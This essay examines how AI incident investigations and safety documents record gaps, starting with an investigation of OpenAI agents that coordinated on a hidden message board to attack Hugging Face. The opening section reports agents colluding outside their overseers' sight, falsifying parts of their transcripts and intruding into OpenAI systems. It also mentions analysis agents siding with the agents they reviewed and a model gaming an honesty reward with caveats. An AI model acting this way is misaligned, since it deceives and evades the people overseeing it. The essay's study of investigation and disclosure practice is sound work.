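In OpenAI's incident, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It then allowed three outside researchers to spend a total of six days at its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an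 AI safety organisation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Much of the report deals with the limits of these findings.

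OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators note that unsanctioned message boards had existed since May and that agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but that both were out of scope. They could check the end date against the transcripts and Hugging Face's own account, but confirming OpenAI's reason for the start date was not their task.

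Nearly everything Wijk and colleagues read dated from 7 July or later, and they say they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. The agreed dates first appear in a footnote in the PDF of their report, while the web version gives the full dates at the top. On the day of publication, Forlini was already giving the scope as 7 to 13 July instead of the agreed dates.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, such as which models took part, what the agents did and whether they concealed it. The investigators say they did not assess whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI published its own report on the same day,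 and the investigators had not seen it beforehand or checked its claims.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, so the report opens by stating that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the text mention it, the investigators could not have made that opening statement, and its absence would have warned readers. This handles the problem behind HL7's "masked" code fairly well, since readers can learn that something important is missing without learning what it is. They still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. OpenAI also limited raw quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the report uses special brackets to mark paraphrases that replace other quotations.

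Wijk and colleagues also estimate how much of the evidence they had. The agents in their set of about 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, but many transcripts had pieces missing, so the investigators could see only a little over 90% of it. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. They could not question the main model involved, or re-run it with altered evidence as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

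Of the investigation's limitations, the three investigators may have worried most about their reliance on AI agents. They had six days and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for them to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to the agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

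The analysis agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive, and a second agent, asked to review the same behaviour, suggested that the first had exaggerated the concern. The investigators saw no clear case of the analysis agents lying but were not confident that they would have noticed one. They thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without the agents.

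A long list of caveats can be insincere. Anthropic once saw a model in training add many caveats to game a reward for honesty. Most of the limits in this report, however, are specific enough to be useful. Knowing that the data cover a little over 90% of the board activity and nothing after 13 July, a reader can judge roughly how far to trust a statement that the investigators found no case of something.

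### How a recorded gap got filled

The published report uses much better data than the investigators first had. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July and initially provided about 80 selected transcripts. It provided about 200 more during the visit, and the complete contents of the message board late on the last day. In their first report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data were.

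On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, but said they were willing to proceed without them as long as the report described the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose the second option, explaining that gathering everything would take substantial extra time, and invited them back for two days to work on the data they already had.

During this second visit they measured the gap using the message board, which was an independent record of what the agents had done. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If the transcripts had been complete, they should have found nearly all of these agents. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could identify the writer of only three of these.

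Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, but three matches out of fifteen made it unlikely that the transcripts covered most of the attack. In their second report, on 7 August, the investigators warned that the set contained a minority of the relevant activity and that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which suggested coverage of roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches.

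OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for various signs of the intrusion. This time it selected them by whether the agent had interacted with the message board, a single, simple criterion that the investigators could understand and check. The new data substantially changed the report. Among other things, the investigators learned that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts.

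The investigators say that OpenAI provided the broader data to address the limitation in their second report. OpenAI had declined a similar request a week and a half earlier, when the investigators knew only that their data might be incomplete. It is hard to know why OpenAI changed its mind, but a plausible reason is that the investigators had since measured a shortfall that OpenAI could reproduce, and planned to publish it.

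Anthropic's July review had no such cross-check. Its staff found the missing transcripts by accident, while preparing material for somebody else.

### Objections to the restricted access

Online critics of the report thought the restrictions were too severe. Some objected that OpenAI had chosen the period and narrowed the questions, leaving out the agents' later intrusion into its own infrastructure. Others criticised the lack of access to the main model and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which it had taken part. One argued that a report could not count as independent if the company under investigation could redact it and refuse access next time. This critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn if they could not examine how the agents' coordination began. A reply correctly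 pointed out that the report states root causes were outside the agreed scope, but the critic was objecting to the scope itself.

The investigators had addressed their independence in the report, before any of these objections. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also describe OpenAI as forthcoming and regard the investigation as a good precedent.

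Nearly all the facts behind the criticism come from the report, which is a good argument for publishing limits this way. But recording a restriction doesn't remove it, and questions about training and the later intrusion stayed unanswered. The admission about judgement calls is less useful than the estimates of missing data, because the investigators don't say which calls they mean, so readers can't correct for them. A public investigator would not solve every such problem, since the NTSB also cut short part of its work on Flight 2574.

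Access has since improved in at least one case. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the Claude incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had further extended METR's access for safety reviews.

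METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains how it was conducted in two short paragraphs before its first finding. The reviewers say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and began work before the broader access existed. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and that its feedback did not change their conclusions.

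### What incident reports should contain

METR had outlined what an independent investigation of this kind might cover before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. As Wijk and colleagues summarise it, the outline includes questions close to six of the seven that they answered:

- which models took part, and whether they were in use or only under test
- what prompts and instructions the agents received
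- what the agents did, in order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether copies of the models worked together

The outline also includes the three topics that the investigation left out: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and what could be done about it. These topics are the most relevant to whether something similar will happen again. The seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed, came from OpenAI.

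The prompt is easy to include, but Forlini found that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the exact wording. The company did not respond when she asked about it. It may have considered the wording unimportant or preferred not to publish it, and readers can't tell which. In Anthropic's incidents, a single false sentence in the prompt mattered a good deal.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay written a month after the investigation, Cotra (2026) also argues for publishing more of the underlying evidence. She warns that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" that AI is safe, because companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. In her view, safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Anthropic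 went some way towards this by publishing the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package, so that other researchers can test the company's interpretation.

Developers have to keep such evidence until somebody asks for it. Wijk and colleagues don't set out rules for record-keeping, but their difficulties suggest what developers should keep. They needed the exact time of each action, transcripts that remained complete when the software restarted, and an early copy of the message board, stored where the agents could not alter it. OpenAI made its copy on 20 July, after agents had gained extensive control of the system that hosted the board, and the investigators could not rule out changes. A preserved version of the main model would have let them test their explanations.

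Anthropic's July review points to a simpler record that lists every test run, whether it could reach the internet, and who last checked.

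## What model cards, system cards and the law ask developers to say about gaps

A deployer, meaning a company or person that puts a model to use, has to decide whether to trust the model before using it, and relies mostly on the documents the developer published at release. The usual formats for these documents all have room to record gaps, but that room is spread across many fields, and a developer can leave most of them blank.

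### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany every trained model, and presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. Systematic errors in commercial models, such as face-recognition software that failed on darker-skinned women, had come to light only after release, and developers published little about where their models worked badly. The format has four places for stating a gap. The paper's sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, shows what might go in them:

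| Field | What the developer should write | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope uses | Uses that people might try but shouldn't | Not suitable for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Conditions that could affect performance, the ones tested, and why the two lists differ | Eight relevant factors, including skin type and lighting; tests on age and gender only |
| Risks and harms | Who might suffer harm, how likely it is and how bad | Notes that the faces belong to celebrities, but names no harms |
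| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test data, further tests needed, and what ideal test data would contain | Race and skin type missing; better data would have labels for skin type, camera and lighting |

The factors field is the best designed of the four. The developer has to list the factors that matter before listing those it tested, so a reader can see which were left out. The smile detector's card lists eight factors. Testing covered two because, according to the card, no public set of smile photographs had labels for the other six.

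Out-of-scope uses are harder to interpret, because a deployer who isn't given a reason can't tell whether the developer tested the use and got poor results or never tested it. The smile detector's card explains why it rules out emotion detection: the people who labelled the photographs judged how a face looked, not what the person felt.

Mitchell and colleagues say that a developer that cannot determine who might suffer harm, or how much, should write that it considered the question and does not know the answer. Later formats could usefully copy this instruction, because it lets readers distinguish an unknown answer from a question left blank.

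The cards have no field for who will close a gap or when. The format also cannot enforce honesty. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and they recommend outside audits in addition to the cards.

### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for the data that developers use to train and test models. It took the idea from electronics, where every component has a datasheet listing its test results and recommended uses.

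Two of their questions deal with gaps. The first is whether the dataset is complete or a sample of something larger. If it is a sample, the creator should say how it was drawn and whether it represents the whole, and explain why if it doesn't. The second is whether any information is missing from individual entries, and why. In a hospital's dataset, for example, the answer to the first question might reveal that there are no rural patients, and the answer to the second that some patients have no blood test results.

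Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before they collect any data. A hospital that notices at that stage that its plan leaves out rural patients can still recruit some. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. But they tell creators to omit questions that do not apply, so when a datasheet has no answer on missing information, readers can't tell whether the entries are complete or the creator skipped the question. Writing "no missing values" would remove the ambiguity.

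Asking developers about gaps seems to help. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that about half the dataset documentation it examined had information on missing values, ranging from none on one website to all on another. In general, creators were much more likely to provide information when the website's form had a field for it.

### STREAM

Much of a modern system card concerns dangerous capabilities, which neither of these formats was designed to cover. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks.) They consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a grader awards one point, half a point or nothing for each.

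Several of the criteria call for gap records:

- If the developer used only some of a benchmark's questions, it should give the full number and explain how it chose.
- If it tested only an earlier or different version of the model, it should estimate how much the released version differs in capability.
- If the testers did not try to get around the model's safeguards, it should explain why.
- If a language model graded the answers, it should state whether anyone checked the grades against those of human experts or another automated grader.
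- It should give results under other conditions, such as with extra tools or fewer safeguards, or state that nobody ran such tests.
- If it has no human scores for comparison, it should explain why and offer another point of reference.

A developer can earn full marks on some of these without having done the work. For example, a developer that never checked its automated grader gets the full point if it admits this and briefly explains why. This is a good scoring rule because it removes one reason to keep quiet, but it also means that a report on poor tests can score well. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

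A more serious limitation is that the grader applies most of the criteria to each test in the report, so tests the developer never ran mostly go ungraded. A developer could document its biology benchmarks perfectly, skip chemistry altogether and lose few points. The standard does require the developer to describe the threats it is worried about, partly so that readers can spot the ones without a test. As with the factors on a model card, readers have to find those gaps themselves, here by comparing the threats with the tests.

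### EvalCards

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter table that people with different levels of expertise can read quickly. For each test, it gives the score, the metric and the style of prompt. The developer also lists the languages and the types of input and output that it tested, as opposed to those the model supports. A deployer who needs Portuguese can see whether the developer tested it. Other rows cover safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders.

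Dhar and colleagues tried the format on three existing models. Many cells contain only "N.A", which does not explain why the information is missing. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, the whole safety row reads "N.A", as does the metric for a general-knowledge test on which the model scored 77.3. That score must have come from some metric, so there "N.A" can only mean that Dhar and colleagues did not find out which one. In the safety row, it could mean that nobody ran any safety tests, that the developer ran some and did not publish them, or that safety tests did not apply. Four or five of HL7's codes for missing data would be enough to distinguish these cases on an EvalCard.

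### Gap statements in published safety reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Two of the examples are still useful, though OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

OpenAI's report on its o3 model included ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures. OpenAI clearly explained in the report that it had changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the benchmark harder and more realistic, so a deployer knows not to compare the result with multiple-choice scores published elsewhere.

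The report was less helpful on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment. It stated that o3 had to choose a single correct answer. In that format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, where a model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier single-answer format may have failed to show a difference between the models. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the report, so OpenAI could not have disclosed that it was departing from it, but it could have warned that two equal scores might reflect the limits of the test.

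Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test. Still, a deployer who saw only Google's chart would have learned that the model was improving but not that it had reached expert level. If Google had added a sentence saying that it made no human comparison, and why, the deployer would have known to look for one.

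Anthropic's documents from 2026 contain several kinds of gap statements. Its newest releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In one exercise for the system card, teams used Mythos on a task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders rated the feasibility of the teams' reports, and no report produced with this or any earlier model has scored above 3 out of 10.

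According to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the teams also had significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's ability. This discloses a limit of the test, because the model might have scored higher than 3 out of 10 if the tools had worked properly. A laboratory with better tools should therefore not treat that score as a ceiling. An estimate of how many points the model lost to these problems would make the disclosure more useful.

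Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model does not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk, but he complains that nobody can tell what score would have crossed it. None of the three reports from 2025 specified what result would overturn its conclusions either. Without that information, a reader can see the score rise from model to model but can't tell how close it is to the threshold.

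Another kind of gap arises when a developer bases its conclusion about one model partly on its assessment of another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying alignment properties. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. This shortcut is reasonable when two models are closely related. Because Anthropic discloses it, deployers of Opus 5 know to revisit the conclusion if Anthropic revises its assessment of Fable 5.

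Developers sometimes have to correct a claim about coverage. Anthropic published its risk report on the Claude Mythos Preview model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on 7 April 2026. The report's changelog shows that three days later the company clarified a passage on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system. The testers had worked on only one key component of the company's monitoring system. Readers who relied on the earlier wording now have reason to ask who has tested the rest. The correction is easy to find because the changelog is on the first page after the title. Anthropic later reworded its description of what its July review had covered, but that change appeared in a different report.

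### What European and Californian law require

Dhar and colleagues note that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before it puts such a model on the market.

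The Code does not require a list of what the company left untested, but several of the report's compulsory contents come close. The company has to describe:

- its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
- the limitations of its safeguards
- foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold
- the access and resources that its testers had
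- its justification, if no independent outside evaluator took part

The Code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office can check the report against this list, but it relies on the company to identify any other risks.

Deployers mostly won't see this report, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Article 53 of the Act separately requires developers to give companies that build a model into their own products documentation that provides a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. An untested area is arguably a limitation, but the Act doesn't say so.

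California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that includes, among other things, the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and the languages it supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card.

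The Act requires a developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own safety framework, but not to disclose any it skipped. The developer must, however, disclose if it used no outside evaluators.

The California Act requires developers to record that they have removed information ("masked" in HL7's terms), but not that they didn't run a test ("not performed"). A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

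SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would probably break this rule by claiming to have tested for a catastrophic risk when it had not. It is harder to say whether an omission would break it, since every sentence in the report might be true.

Neither regime requires developers to tell the public which areas they did not test. The smallest useful change would be to make developers list the risks in their own frameworks that they have not tested on the released version. They already have the frameworks, so the list would take little work to compile.

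### Objections to full disclosure

One objection is that disclosure helps people who want to misuse a model. For example, a test question about making a virus more dangerous might help someone do it. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers redact such details. In their example, the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps are hidden, but a reader can still see how hard the task is. If a detail is too sensitive even for a redacted version, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's confirmation in the report, although the body can confirm only what the developer chose to show it.

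The objection that disclosure helps attackers is stronger for gaps than for results. If a developer discloses that nobody has tested a model's safeguards in Swahili, an attacker learns which language to try. But attackers can also find a weak safeguard easily by experiment, whereas a deployer who doesn't know about it has no reason to add a filter. If a gap would be hard for attackers to find, the developer could publish the general area and give the details only to customers and a government institute.

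Trade secrets are a more common reason for leaving things out. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication can never be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, redacted if necessary. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report.

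This is a good argument for keeping training methods private, but a gap record rarely needs to mention them. A statement such as "We did not repeat these tests on the released version" reveals no technique. It may embarrass the developer by revealing that the launch was rushed, but that is hardly a trade secret. Auditors would also need to keep gap records of their own. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include its assumptions and to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

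Legal exposure is probably the strongest objection for a company's lawyers. A developer that writes "we did not test for this" creates evidence that it knew about the risk, which someone who suffers harm could use in court. SB 53 may make developers more reluctant to record gaps, because it penalises misleading statements and the easiest way to avoid making one is to say less. But it is hard to accuse a developer of misleading anyone about a gap that it described precisely. The scandals that McCaslin and colleagues cite as warnings, such as Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests, involved companies that hid or distorted what they knew. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing. Lawmakers could protect good-faith gap records in a similar way, though they would have to make sure that a developer couldn't escape liability for a dangerous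 omission just by writing it down.

The last objection is length. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of an earlier Anthropic system card, mentions that the card runs to 319 pages and that the reviewer skips parts of it, although he reads these cards for every major release. *GPT 5.5*, on Mowshowitz's blog, calls one of OpenAI's shorter cards stingy compared with Anthropic's. More pages would not necessarily help if, as with the Nimrod, the people who approve the work don't read the documents properly.

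Gap records should be short and come first. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their own criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. No record can list every test that nobody ran, so a sensible limit would be gaps that could change a deployer's decision. These would include untested risks from the developer's own framework, untested languages that it advertises support for, and important differences between the tested model and the released one.

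### Illustration: from a vague limitation to a gap record

The model and all the details in this example are invented. Suppose that a system card contains this sentence:

> As with all language models, safeguards may be less effective in some languages.

This is true of every model on the market, so it can't help a deployer choose between them or decide what to do. A usable gap record might read:

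> We tested the safeguards against misuse in English, Spanish and Mandarin, on the version of 3 March. We did not test the other 37 supported languages, because we had no qualified graders for them. We did not repeat the tests on the released version of 20 March, which had two more weeks of training. Deployers must not offer the model to the public in an untested language unless they have added their own filter and tested it. The head of safeguards testing is responsible for closing this gap. Her team will test English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and Arabic on the released version by 30 June and update this entry. We have no date for the remaining 35 languages.

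The developer tested three of the 40 languages, but none on the version that customers will use. A deployer with Spanish-speaking customers might run a few checks of its own and go ahead. One with Hindi-speaking customers could wait until July, and one that needs Finnish now knows it will have to do the testing itself.

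## What published safety documents leave out, and how readers take it

Several research groups have gone through developers' published safety documents and counted what is missing. They found many gaps, but the counts are easy to misread because the researchers usually can't tell whether a developer skipped a test, kept the result private or published it somewhere they didn't look. Other readers have the same problem and less time to investigate. Economists and psychologists have studied how people react to missing information, but rarely with AI documents.

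### Limitations sections on Hugging Face

*Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early count of which sections of Hugging Face model cards contained any text. About three quarters of the cards described the model's training, but only about 17% had a limitations section and 15% an evaluation section. The environmental impact section was the least common, at 2%.

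These figures are now out of date, and anyone, including students and hobbyists, can upload a model to the site. On a hobbyist's card, an empty limitations section probably means the author gave the subject no thought. A filled section doesn't prove much either, because a stock sentence about language models in general counts the same as a precise record of a gap.

### Why transparency scores fell in 2025

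Large companies have the staff to complete their documentation, but they often leave much of it out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into a company's main model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average was just under 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

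The researchers asked the companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers gathered public information themselves, using AI agents to search and checking the results by hand. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. A lost point can therefore mean that a company refuses to disclose something, that the searchers missed it, or that nobody at the company wrote it down.

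The 2024 edition suggests that the last of these is common. For the first time, the researchers asked companies for reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data. They had had nothing to disclose, but a suspicious reader might have taken their earlier silence as a sign that they were hiding a workforce.

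The 17-point fall reflects changes to the index as well as companies disclosing less. The researchers revised the indicators between the two editions and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies, two of which tied for last. But AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only 2, a difference that tougher indicators alone can't easily explain, since both companies faced the same ones. Mistral lost 37, though it had submitted a report in 2024 and the researchers had to find the information themselves in 2025.

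Most companies publish results from tests of capabilities and risks. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. The companies may be hiding the overlap or may never have measured it.

### "None" and "None found" in the AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues handled this ambiguity more carefully than most auditors in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 widely used agents, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, in 45 fields each. They wrote "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist, "None found" when they had found no public information, and "Not applicable" when the field was irrelevant to the agent. These labels are a short version of HL7's list of codes, and readers can tell from a single entry how much the auditors knew.

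Eight of the fields concern safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers could document testing by outsiders for only three agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

One of the eight fields is for known incidents, and only eight agents had any incidents or reported security concerns, so up to 22 of the 135 blanks may mean that there was nothing to report. The researchers also recorded only information about the agent itself, not the model underneath it, so a blank for safety tests doesn't mean that nobody tested any part of the product. If a company builds on GPT or Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic may have tested the model thoroughly. Leaving out those tests is defensible, because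 a model with access to a customer's database can do harm that tests of the model alone would not reveal.

Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and just four of the 30 offered substantive comments. A company that ignores such a request has passed up an easy chance to fill a gap, so a blank that remains after the request is slightly more informative than one that nobody asked about.

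The distinction between "None" and "None found" is easily lost when other people summarise the results, and the paper's own overview chart shows both in the same grey. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, an announcement from the lead researcher's university, Cambridge, describes developers as "withholding" evidence of their safety practices. The word implies that the evidence exists, but the researchers had established that it was not public, and some of it may not exist.

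### The audit of Chinese developers

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives the main figures for the 857 models that the companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026:

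| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

For the remaining 13 releases, the companies presumably disclosed something about safety, but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to a particular model. The nine matter most to a deployer, because anyone who adopted one of the other 848 models on launch day had no published safety result for that model.

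An average of 95 releases per company must include many minor versions, and each counts as much as a flagship model. A figure weighted by number of users might look better or worse. The figures also cover only Chinese companies, so on their own they can't show that these companies disclose less than their Western competitors.

The companies could have tested the 813 models privately, so the figures don't show that the models went untested. Outsiders have certainly tested some Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese state, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI), three of the companies in the SemiAnalysis audit. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". But it anonymises most of the results it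 reports, so a deployer may learn that some Chinese model is high risk without learning which one.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately, as with the Model Reports that go to the EU's AI Office. If this practice spreads, a gap in a developer's public documents becomes weaker evidence that the developer did no work, though the public is no better informed.

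### What a completeness score measures

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the search for gaps. It collects published test results from existing databases and leaderboards and shows readers which details are missing. The system is separate from Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

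The system gives each benchmark a completeness score, which is the share of 28 fields that contain information, with partial credit for partly filled fields. The fields include the benchmark's purpose, scoring method and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, or about three of the 28 fields.

Reuel and colleagues say that the score measures how adequately a test is reported, not how rigorous it is. As with STREAM, a poor test can therefore score well, and an excellent one will score close to zero if nobody has described it properly.

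The low median may also be partly due to the system itself. Much of the background information comes from another project's automatically generated benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description. For the other two thirds, many fields would be empty even if the benchmark's creators had published a thorough paper. The field for whether a benchmark or model is still maintained was empty everywhere, but it exists only in the new system and depends on developers volunteering the information. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is fair, but a platform with better sources might show fewer gaps.

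The results on reproducibility are easier to interpret, because a blank can't mean that the missing detail did not exist. To repeat a test, a researcher needs at least the model's temperature (a setting for how random its answers are) and its maximum output length. Tests of agents also require a plan and a statement of limits. At least one necessary detail was missing for 96.5% of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Every test used some temperature, even if only the default, so when it is missing, whoever ran the test either did not record it or did not pass it on.

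In the 180 cases where a developer and an independent tester had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the independent testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, and readers can't find out why without the settings.

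### Why silence should, in theory, disappear

Economists have an argument that developers should not be able to withhold bad results for long, even if no law requires disclosure. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that if buyers are suspicious enough of silence, nearly every seller is better off disclosing. Economists call this unraveling.

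Suppose three developers have each tested what share of misuse their safeguards block, and the results are 90%, 60% and 30%. Customers know that all three ran the test and what the results were, but not which developer got which. They pay more for safeguards they expect to block more. Each developer can publish its result at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie.

| Results still unpublished | What customers expect from a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
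|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 30% | 60% | The developer with 90% |
| 60%, 30% | 45% | The developer with 60% |
| 30% | 30% | Nobody |

If all three developers stay silent, customers expect the average, 60%, so the best developer gains by publishing its higher figure. Customers then know that a silent developer has either 60% or 30%. They expect 45%, so the middle developer publishes too. Only the worst developer is still silent, and customers can infer that its figure is 30%.

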